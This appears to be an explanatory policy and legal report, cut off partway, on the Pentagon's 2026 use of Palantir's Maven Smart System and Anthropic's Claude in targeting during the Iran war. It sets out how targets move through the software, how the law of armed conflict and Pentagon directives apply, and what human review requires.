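# Legal limits on the Pentagon's use of AI in the Iran war

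## What the Pentagon promised and what the AI tools did

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that runs American military operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System (Maven), a software platform from the data company Palantir, in its part of the air campaign. Officers use Maven to combine intelligence from many sensors, see possible targets on a map and take them through the steps leading to a strike. When the war began, Maven also included Claude, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and draft plans in ordinary language.

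The Pentagon answers legal questions about these tools with a short assurance. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring. "AI is not making lethal decisions." On 7 May, CNN's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* compared that assurance with the rules. Its reporter, Lyngaas, asked the department about its latest legal guidance on AI in war. An unnamed official replied with a statement that cited the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons and maintained that a human operator had always been in the loop. The official added that responsibility for lawful use rests with that operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

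Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limit on where a military may use AI in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Legal experts told CNN that the speed of the new tools also raises the problem of when, and how often, a human has to step in. Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer to the country's top military officer, likened the present approach to sprinting with scissors.

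Hegseth's sentence therefore makes two claims that need separate tests. "We follow the law" commits the Pentagon only to what the law requires. "Humans make decisions" is a claim about practice, and testing it requires knowing what the software does before the human decides. A commander who picks from a list has made a decision, but many earlier choices determined what was on the list.

### A target's path through Maven

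The fullest public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The paper draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents, news reports and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. It does not follow a single real strike in Iran from start to finish, so the account below combines what Maven can do with what people have said about its use in this war.

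CENTCOM's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, by Manson's count, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Maven brings drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents together on one map. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* adds the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets. Before Maven, analysts collected this material from unconnected systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, has said that they spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Officials have confirmed this first step, gathering the data, on the record. Neither CSIS nor Defense One explains whether Maven warns a user that a database entry is old.

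Computer-vision models, programs that recognise objects in images, then search live satellite and drone footage. When a model finds a potential target, a yellow box appears around it on screen, and a human analyst is responsible for reviewing the label. Image recognition is the oldest part of the system. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. This step is well documented, but CSIS gives no error rate for the detections over Iran.

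Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer that connects language models to Maven. Palantir's documents list several tools on that layer, including one for analysing uploaded documents, one that provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and one for building new functions on top of a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

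The evidence for what Claude actually did in Iran, as opposed to what it can do, comes mostly from anonymous sources. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cited two unnamed sources who confirmed that US forces had used the model in the opening attack and were still using it. The Pentagon had not said exactly how. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told CBS that it used Claude to synthesise documents and make logistics and supply chains more efficient, "among other tasks" in the network's paraphrase, and those other tasks are the ones relevant to this report.

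### Did Claude suggest targets?

Press accounts differ on Claude's role in targeting. Capital Brief, relaying the Washington Post's sources, reports that Claude is embedded in Maven, which provides real-time targeting and target prioritisation for operations in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) goes further, saying that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate target lists by type (radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes, senior commanders) and rank the entries by strategic importance.

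A New York Times report on the American missile that hit a primary school in the town of Minab on the first day of the war describes a smaller role for Claude. The report, which also ran in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), says Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One likewise treats the model as an add-on, comparing it to a sophisticated interface that makes the operator's job simpler. Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate large language models. According to Shashank Joshi of The Economist, Claude helps synchronise the other modules but does not recommend targets directly.

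The Post's sources, as Capital Brief relays them, credit the targeting to Maven, the whole platform, while the Times describes Claude, one component of it. Both accounts can be true if other parts of Maven produce the candidates and Claude helps an officer search and sort them. But the word "directly" is ambiguous. If an officer asks for the most important coastal radar sites and the language model returns ten of them in order, a reader could fairly call the result either a set of points of interest or a list of suggested targets. No public record shows what officers typed in or what came back, so how much Claude influenced any particular strike remains unknown. The safest reading is that Claude helped people find and order candidates, since the evidence for a larger role is thin.

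### From candidate to strike

The next step is better documented, because Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it publicly at a Palantir conference in March. Once a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, ships or other units that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. News reports tend to confuse this ranking of units with the separate ranking of targets by importance. Stanley said one system now handled the work from identifying a target to acting on it, which had previously needed eight or nine systems.

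Human approval belongs between the suggestion and the weapon. Defense One sets out the standard planning process, again following Joshi:

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a given scenario.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions.
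4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. A plans directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff issue air tasking orders to the units that will carry out the strikes.

Maven speeds up at least some of these stages but does not, on paper, remove any of the people. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target, according to Defense One, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, has presented the tools as a way for leaders to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare is more guarded and writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order. That caution is reasonable, because the Pentagon has said that a person approved each strike but has not told the public how long that person spent on the review or what they looked at.

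After approval, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects through the same sensor feeds. Klare writes that once damage reports arrive, the system can review them and produce a new target list within minutes. Because the results of each round feed into the next, an early mistake about what a building is could persist through several rounds if nobody rechecks the original entry.

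### Why Maven is not an autonomous weapon

Much public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapon systems, which Pentagon policy defines as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that patrols an area, recognises a radar and dives on it without human approval would qualify. Maven, as its operators describe it, is a decision-support tool, meaning software that gathers or ranks information, or recommends actions, but does not itself release a weapon. It can put a box around the radar, place it high on a list of targets and propose an aircraft to destroy it, but a person has to order the attack. Claude's reported role in Iran was also decision support.

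Autonomous weapons differ from decision-support tools in who or what triggers the force, which has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. A crude mine-like device can be autonomous, while a far more capable language model that only offers advice is not. How much the human contributes also varies among users of decision-support tools. One officer may spend an hour on a recommendation and reject it, while another may accept fifty in a row at a glance.

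Rules about autonomous weapons mostly address the machine that fires, and Maven is used before that stage. When CNN asked about AI in war generally, the Pentagon official cited the directive on autonomous weapons. That directive covers the drone in the example above better than it covers the list a commander chose from in the Iran campaign.

### How many targets

The quality of human review matters mainly because of the scale of the campaign. In the first 24 hours of the war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed. By 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Klare lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, which together make up less than two-fifths of the total. The White House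 maintained that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but the New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

The campaign's 13,000 targets in 38 days average out to about 340 a day, and the opening day ran at roughly three times that rate. Retired General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor at CENTCOM, said in April that the command had built a system able to handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". For most of the campaign, CENTCOM was working well below the rate its software could sustain. Kurilla's figure does not show whether the command's lawyers and intelligence officers could have kept up with that rate.

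The staffing numbers give some reason to worry. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reputedly the most efficient in American history. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the Airborne Corps needed about 20. Results from exercises may not hold in a war, and CENTCOM's headcount in the Iran campaign is not public. Manson also quotes an anonymous official who credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That estimate deserves less weight than the exercises because it comes from one unnamed person.

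These totals count targets struck, so they don't measure how much the AI contributed. They mix sites that software flagged during the war with sites that analysts may have kept on file for years, including some, such as air bases, that can be found without a language model.

### Claude's removal and the state of the war

The Pentagon no longer uses Claude. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on the model's use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. The war started the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven. Trump's order allowed six months to phase the model out, so its use in the opening strikes fell within that period.

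Replacing Anthropic's tools took most of the year. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified systems to other suppliers and had finished the Maven work "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than either. Later that month, Anthropic lost its challenge to the Pentagon's blacklisting in a federal appeals court, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In early October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The department had aimed to finish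 by the end of August but overran because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's reporting.

Claude was in Maven for the opening strikes. A ceasefire took hold on 8 April and collapsed on 8 July, and Michael's "months ago" does not establish which company's model was in Maven when fighting resumed. Anyone investigating a strike from that later period would need to identify the model first, because different models may make different errors.

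Maven has become more important. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that by September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to the department's AI chief. The legal questions about Claude's work on target lists now apply to ChatGPT and Grok wherever they do the same work.

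They may also apply to further strikes on Iran. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that two major diplomatic efforts since February had paused the fighting, but neither had produced a lasting agreement. The war has no final settlement, though the two governments were negotiating quietly in November. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reports that Trump told CNN on 8 November that renewed American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress.

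### Law, policy and contract

Three kinds of rules apply to a tool like Maven, and people who argue about "the rules" for military AI often treat them as one. The three kinds differ in who writes them and who can revoke them.

Binding law comes from outside the Pentagon. States make the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how war may be fought, through treaties and long practice. Congress passes statutes, including the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. A defence secretary cannot waive either. The law of armed conflict obliges commanders to minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible whatever technology they use, and judge advocates, the military's own lawyers, advise them on how. These general duties therefore govern the use of AI even where no rule mentions it.

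The Pentagon sets its own internal policy, which includes the 2023 Directive 3000.09 and the AI guidelines it adopted in 2020, during Trump's first term. Both call for "appropriate levels" of human judgment, and Lyngaas notes that the directive leaves open what counts as appropriate. Policy can be more specific than law and can address matters the law doesn't cover. It binds the people who work for the department, but the department's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country.

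A contract binds only the parties that sign it. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weaponry. An administration official told Axios that those categories contained considerable grey area and that negotiating individual uses with a supplier was unworkable (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Such a clause adds nothing to the law, so any limits must come from the other two kinds of rule. As stated, neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented Claude from helping an officer sort a target list that a human then approved.

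In reply to Anthropic, the Pentagon argued to CBS News that the company's worries were not material because mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and internal policies already restricted fully autonomous weapons. The assurance about weapons is weaker, because the department wrote that rule and could withdraw it, while it has no power to repeal the surveillance law. For the rest, Michael's answer was that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

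## What the law of armed conflict requires when software suggests a target

The most detailed written rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, so it does not apply as a treaty to the fighting between them. Most of its targeting rules still bind them as customary international law, the rules that bind every state because states have long followed them and treat them as law. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, by a group of legal scholars, and Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2026) both say that the protocol's core targeting provisions generally reflect customary law.

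The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply as treaties, but they mostly protect people who have fallen into enemy hands and contain little guidance for an officer choosing from a list of buildings. The older Hague Regulations of 1907 provide that a belligerent's right to choose its means of injuring the enemy "is not unlimited". Most of the law on targeting is therefore customary law, which governments can interpret differently because it has no single agreed text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, holds that attackers owe civilians "constant care" throughout an operation. The United States does not accept this as a customary rule, though the scholars writing for Just Security do.

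The Pentagon sets out its reading of the law of armed conflict in its Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that the Manual gives the department's personnel authoritative guidance but does not necessarily reflect the views of the US government as a whole. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Sara Jacobs complained in 2023 that the Manual called only for "feasible precautions" rather than "all feasible precautions". Although the Manual is not itself law, it is a good standard for judging Hegseth's claim that "we follow the law", because a strike that fails the Manual's tests breaks the law as the Pentagon understands it.

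Whether the United States could lawfully start the war is a separate matter. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to get approval from Congress for a war or move to end it. In the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), published on 21 April, the department's legal adviser called the campaign "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict" and justified it as self-defence and defence of Israel. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that the statement came days before the 1973 statute's deadline of 1 May. Dannenbaum, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Over 100 international law experts warn*, had already called the attack a clear violation of the Charter. A reply on Just Security found the adviser's reasoning "legally unpersuasive", while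 another contributor there objected that the war's critics were too certain about a complex case. The rules for an individual strike bind both sides equally, whoever started the war, and a government that describes an ongoing armed conflict has accepted that the law of armed conflict governs it.

### A compound near the top of the list

Suppose a walled compound at the edge of a town appears near the top of an officer's ranked target list. An image-recognition model has put a box around the compound, and a language model has written a summary identifying it as the regional headquarters of a missile unit. That identification comes from a single database entry that an analyst made seven years ago, but the screen does not show the entry's date.

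The basic rule is distinction, which requires parties to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants and other military objectives. The Manual and Protocol I share a two-part definition of when objects count as military objectives. An object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, its location, its purpose or the way the enemy uses it. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

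The compound could be a military objective by nature if it is a working command post. An ordinary warehouse becomes one by use if the missile unit stores munitions in it, and by purpose if the unit is fitting it out with military communications and plans to move in. A site can also qualify by location if the ground itself has military value, for instance because it overlooks the only road to the port. But if the unit left five years ago and nothing suggests that it will return, the compound is a civilian object again. The Just Security scholars give the example of the primary school in Minab, which had been a Revolutionary Guard facility many years before a US missile hit it.

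A site must meet the definition of a military objective when it is attacked, but the database entry records only what was there earlier. Software can help bring the entry up to date by lining up seven years of satellite images, counting vehicles and antennas, searching intercepted signals for the unit's name, and setting out the evidence for and against the label. A person still has to judge whether the current activity there contributes effectively to military action, and whether destroying the site now would bring a definite advantage. A high rank on the list does not settle either question, because ranking only compares candidates with one another. A compound can score well on recorded importance and still offer no advantage if the unit has left.

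Labeling a target can also settle a disputed legal question before a lawyer sees it. The Manual treats some "war-sustaining" economic objects, such as oil facilities, as military objectives, while many states and commentators want a closer link to military action. If the compound belonged to an oil exporter whose revenue pays for missiles, filing it under "military" in a database would apply the American view, and the officer reading the summary might never learn that this view is disputed.

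### When nobody is sure what the building is

If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is making military use of an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that the enemy is not. A walled compound with no sign on the gate may not obviously qualify for that presumption, since walls are as common around barracks as around clinics.

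For years the Pentagon held, as the 2016 edition of the Manual put it, that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The department reversed itself in July 2023, and commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. On its face this covers more than the protocol's rule on buildings, because it applies to objects generally, not only those that normally serve civilian purposes.

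The rest of the revised passage qualifies the presumption. To overcome it, a commander needs "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, and must use professional judgement in forming that belief. The Manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected from the attack. Commanders who meet these conditions and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt", but not on mere speculation. In the Manual's example, a commander who knows only that a man is of military age may not treat him as a fighter.

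A seven-year-old entry does not by itself overcome the presumption. It is more than speculation about the past, because an analyst presumably had reasons for writing it. But using it as evidence of what the compound is today means assuming that nothing has changed, and nothing in the entry supports that assumption. An officer who knows the entry's date therefore has grounds to investigate the compound but not yet to attack it.

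Lawyers disagree about how much the 2023 change achieved. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (2023), Voss argued that a commander seems to need the same evidence under both editions, although starting from the presumption that a building is protected may make people weigh their doubts differently. Voss worried that vague language could make decision-makers afraid to act or give them something to exploit, but thought most would go on behaving reasonably. Charles Dunlap wrote in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) that the presumption could endanger both civilians and troops. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts questioned the word "presumption" itself in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). Human Rights Watch summarizes the rule much more strictly than the Manual does, saying that an attacker must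 presume an object is civilian where there is doubt, without mentioning that any doubt is tolerable.

A tool can express doubt as a number, which is useful if everyone understands what the number measures. A score of 92 per cent might mean that the image closely resembles other headquarters in the training data. It would not mean a 92 per cent chance that the compound is a military objective today, because the model has not applied the legal test. A cut-off in the software cannot replace the commander's judgement. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, noted the habit of treating the required certainty as a single threshold, and Voss doubted that anyone could set specific levels before an operation, because the right level depends on the case. If Maven's designers hid every candidate below 80 per cent, they would be fixing the same level in advance for a clinic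 and a radar site, although the Manual directs the commander to work out the level each time.

### Checking before the attack

The duty to take feasible precautions turns the officer's doubt into work. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must look for other ways of getting the same advantage at less risk to civilians. The Manual counts a precaution as feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the conditions of the moment, with humanitarian and military considerations both included. Its examples read almost like a checklist for the compound:

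- reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information behind the assessment;
- checking the location against lists of protected and sensitive sites;
- looking again at previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, and whenever new information arrives;
- gathering more information, for instance by looking at the place through a drone or satellite;
- confirming, during the attack, that the object in view is the intended target;
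- communicating with the people at the site, including by some kinds of warning.

Software can do much of this. It can pull up the entry's date, request a new image, compare the coordinates with a no-strike list and search public maps for a clinic at that address. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 recommends using public sources to find civilians in urban fighting and suggests that AI could help collect them. The ICRC also wants developers to let users see how current the underlying data are, which would make the weakness in this case immediately visible.

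Some checks are less independent than they look. If the staff who keep the no-strike list rely on the same old database that still marks the compound as a headquarters, the list will omit a clinic that opened there four years ago. The target would then pass both checks because of one outdated record. The ICRC warns that an error in one decision-support tool can compound in this way through a whole planning process. Confirming the "intended target" during the attack guards against hitting the wrong building, but the crew may identify the right building and still not know that its occupants have changed.

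A person has to decide which checks are practicable and whether their results are good enough, and the type of operation affects that decision. Just Security's scholars distinguish deliberate targeting, which deals with known targets hours or days ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with threats or opportunities that appear at short notice. The legal standard is the same for both, but a moving missile launcher may be gone in minutes, which leaves less time for checks than a fixed compound does. Voss asks how long it would take to get more information and how long the attacker has before the advantage changes or the danger to friendly forces becomes immediate. For a building that has stood for years, the time available will usually be much longer than the time needed.

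When the Pentagon announced the 2023 revision, however, it stressed that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflict. Voss acknowledges that feasibility also depends on other demands on people and sensors, and a headquarters with hundreds of targets a day cannot give each one its best analyst. Commanders therefore have a fair reason to rank the checks, but a poor one for skipping a two-minute look at the date of an entry, particularly when they chose the pace themselves. The Manual's chapter on principles, which appears in the *Read-Ahead Packet* (2024) for a training exercise, says firmly that military necessity cannot excuse a breach of the law, because states had the pressures of war in mind when they wrote the law.

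The duty also covers how and when to strike a verified target. A smaller weapon might destroy the communications room and leave the street standing. At night the offices might be empty, but families might be asleep next door. Attackers must give an effective warning when circumstances permit, and the Just Security scholars think they do when the target is fixed and surprise is not part of the plan. Software can model the blast for each weapon, but the officer has to decide whether the safer option would achieve enough militarily.

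### Weighing the harm

Suppose that fresh images and intercepted calls confirm that the missile unit is in the main building, and also show a clinic and a row of family houses inside the north wall. The main building is a military objective, but proportionality forbids the attack if the commander should expect harm to civilians and their property that would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" expected from the strike. If the unit had left, there would be no military advantage to weigh, and the strike would be unlawful even if it was unlikely to injure anyone.

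Computers have long helped with one side of this comparison. Some states use them to estimate incidental civilian casualties, according to the ICRC, and commanders treat the figure as one source among several. An AI tool might improve the estimate by predicting how many people are in the clinic at each hour. It might also trace less direct effects, such as the failure of the town's water pumps if a strike destroys the generator in the compound that powers them. Commanders must count indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable, so a tool that reveals more of it also increases the harm they must weigh.

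These estimates depend on data that armed forces often lack. In Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, a former member of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence described an "acute civilian data deficit", with vast amounts of information about enemy forces and comparatively little about the civilians around them. A casualty estimate for the compound would be too low if the model had good data on the missile unit but none on the clinic.

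The other half of the comparison, military advantage, is harder to automate. The Manual acknowledges that commanders are weighing "unlike quantities and values". No formula equates destroying a headquarters with harming a given number of patients, and the advantage may change within a day if the unit's commander leaves. Legal specialists told Lyngaas that nobody should hand this moral judgement to a machine. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces what it calls "quantification logics" from the Vietnam War to present-day AI tools. It also states that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. A commander who accepts an estimate of twelve dead has therefore missed a step if a different weapon would have reduced it to two.

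Deciding who counts as a civilian, and how much weight each civilian gets, is also partly a legal choice. Voss explains that the Manual's language leaves unclear whether a commander may give less weight to civilians who work in or on a military objective. If the compound's cooks and cleaners are civilians, leaving them out of a program's total assumes that the commander may give them less weight.

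### Calling it off

Protocol I also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The Just Security scholars describe a corresponding duty under customary law. Forces must do everything feasible to confirm a target's status before they engage it, and must keep verifying it while they carry out the attack. Earlier approval of a target is therefore not enough to justify a later strike.

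At the compound, a drone feed an hour before launch might show patients queuing at a side entrance, or lorries carrying away the unit's equipment. Software is well suited to watching for such changes because it can monitor many feeds at once, and the ICRC has proposed tools that alert forces to the presence of civilians. An alert only helps if somebody with the authority to stop the strike receives it in time, and that person then has to decide what it means. Departing lorries could mean that the unit is abandoning the building, which would end the case for the strike, or sending out missiles, which would strengthen it.

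The word "apparent" does not excuse a commander whose headquarters had footage and did not watch it, because the separate duty to verify covers footage that staff could feasibly have watched.

### Is law that ignores technology enough?

Defenders of the Pentagon's position can point out that none of the answers about the compound depended on AI. A clerk with a card index could have produced the same outdated entry, and the strike's legality would have depended on the same facts. The ICRC agrees that the law of armed conflict applies to every means and method of warfare, including AI (*Frequently asked questions*). It also insists that the people who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. That comes close to the Pentagon official's statement to CNN that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping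 use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes a similar promise from Admiral Cooper: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

The two positions differ on what a human decision must involve. The ICRC holds that a person must determine whether an attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available. Under that standard, someone who launches an attack solely on the software's output is a "human rubber stamp". Cooper's promise could still be true in that case, because a person made the final decision.

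Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision-support tools can weaken the judgement on which compliance depends. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. Another is the use of statistical inference where the law requires a qualitative judgement. The organisation fears that protection will gradually weaken as governments get used to treating probabilities as legal assessments. The ICRC (2026), in a paper mainly about autonomous weapons, also warned that using AI in targeting could erode existing limits.

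States do not necessarily need a new treaty on target lists. The ICRC wants binding new rules for autonomous weapons, but for decision-support tools it has so far published preliminary recommendations on testing, training, legal review and design, and it leaves open what form any further rules should take. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* urges regulators to shift their focus from autonomous weapons to the neglected risks of these tools. Chatham House considers a binding international framework unlikely in the short term. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, argues that protection depends less on how well the technology performs than on the legal discipline, transparency and human judgement around it.

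The law of armed conflict applies whatever technology is used, but it is only partly sufficient. It is enough to condemn a strike on a former headquarters that nobody rechecked. It does not require the screen to show an entry's age, an analyst to spend a minimum time on each candidate, or the software to keep a record of what it recommended. New rules are needed to impose these measures, which would stop such a strike before it happened.

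### What a reasonable commander may rely on

Gary Corn, the former senior military lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was "reasonable or unreasonable to rely on the intelligence", including any AI output. This fits the general rule that lawyers judge a targeting decision by the information reasonably available at the time to the people who planned, approved and carried out the attack, not by what investigators learn afterward.

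A strike's outcome therefore doesn't settle whether the commander acted lawfully. One commander might order new images of the compound, have an analyst compare them with intercepted calls, see soldiers at the gate and approve the strike, only to learn that the soldiers were guarding a relief warehouse. That commander hit a civilian object but may well have acted lawfully. Another might approve the strike based only on the old entry, and the missile unit happens to be inside. The building was a military objective, but the commander still breached the duty of precaution by skipping feasible checks.

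How much reasonableness the Manual demands is open to argument. Its phrase "honest and genuine belief" sounds as if sincerity were enough. Voss thinks the better reading requires a decision that is both sincere and reasonable, because the same passage calls for professional judgement. But Voss also notes that Geoff Corn (not Gary Corn) has shown how others could read the passage as a purely subjective test or as giving commanders very wide discretion. A commander who sincerely trusted the software would nearly always pass a purely subjective test. Gary Corn's question would then hardly need an answer, which is a good reason to prefer Voss's reading.

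If a commander's reliance on a tool has to be reasonable, that judgment depends on what the commander knew, or could easily have found out, about the tool. This includes whether anyone had tested it on this kind of target, how often it had been wrong, and whether its sources were independent of one another. Gary Corn thinks commanders or their advisers have to know where intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it. The ICRC would limit decision-support tools to tasks for which armed forces have specifically tested and reviewed them. By either standard, a commander who had a fixed target and time to ask how old the information was, but approved the attack without asking, would struggle to defend that decision. If the software had flagged a clinic, ignoring the flag without looking into it would also be hard to call reasonable.

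The reasonableness test still has two weaknesses. It depends partly on what other professionals do, so if every headquarters comes to accept unexplained summaries, accepting them will begin to look normal. The legal standard itself could then contribute to the drift that Human Rights Watch describes. The test also assesses each person separately. An analyst who trusts the database, a judge advocate who trusts the analyst's summary and a commander who trusts the judge advocate may all be acting reasonably, even though nobody was responsible for keeping the database entry up to date. Separate rules on liability determine whether anyone answers for the deaths.

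### Do cheap checks raise the standard?

The Manual's definition of "feasible" supports an argument that AI could make legal duties stricter. If feasible precautions are whatever is practicable, a check that may not have been required when it took an analyst two days is required now that a program can do it in ten seconds. A force that can generate a thousand candidate targets a day with software could also use software to look for recent signs of civilian life at each address. With Maven's sources on one screen, a commander would also find it harder to argue that the contrary evidence was in somebody else's system.

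The Pentagon can reply that the duty concerns resources "reasonably available" and does not oblige a military to buy or build every possible protective tool. The writer from the civilian protection centre argues that it is technically possible to use AI to keep no-strike lists up to date, model the knock-on effects of strikes on infrastructure and speed up assessments of civilian harm afterwards. But the department appeared to have no programme dedicated to these uses within an AI budget of more than $13 billion for 2026. If feasibility depended only on the tools a military already had, it could limit its duties by not investing in ways to meet them. The ICRC tries to prevent this by applying the duties of care and precaution to the development of decision-support tools as well as their use. Washington has less reason to accept that step because it rejects the wider duty of constant care.

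Quick automated checks have drawbacks. A program that searches public maps for clinics will miss one that opened last month, and an officer who sees no clinic in the results may then not look at the live feed. If the program wrongly flags half the targets on the list, staff will learn to ignore its warnings. Analysts may also use the time saved to approve more targets instead of examining each one more closely.

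The argument is still strong for tools the attacker already has. A commander with ready access to current images of the compound, and hours before the aircraft leaves, would struggle to claim that looking at them was impracticable. The argument is much weaker for a civilian-tracking system that exists only as a proposal, since no commander can use it. The law has no settled answer for the cases in between, where the software could perform a function but nobody has switched it on, such as a warning beside any entry older than a year. The Pentagon could supply an answer by making the warning compulsory.

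## Pentagon directives on autonomous weapons and AI

The Pentagon could order such a warning without waiting for Congress or a treaty, because it writes its own rules on military software. The rule its officials cite most often is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a shorter 2012 version whose ten-year term had ended. The trade outlet Breaking Defense judged the new text clearer, but without major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

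The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again and required a review every year. No new version had appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 text, which was in force when the war began, was still the latest public version.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

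The directive binds every part of the Pentagon, including regional commands such as CENTCOM. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and of semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

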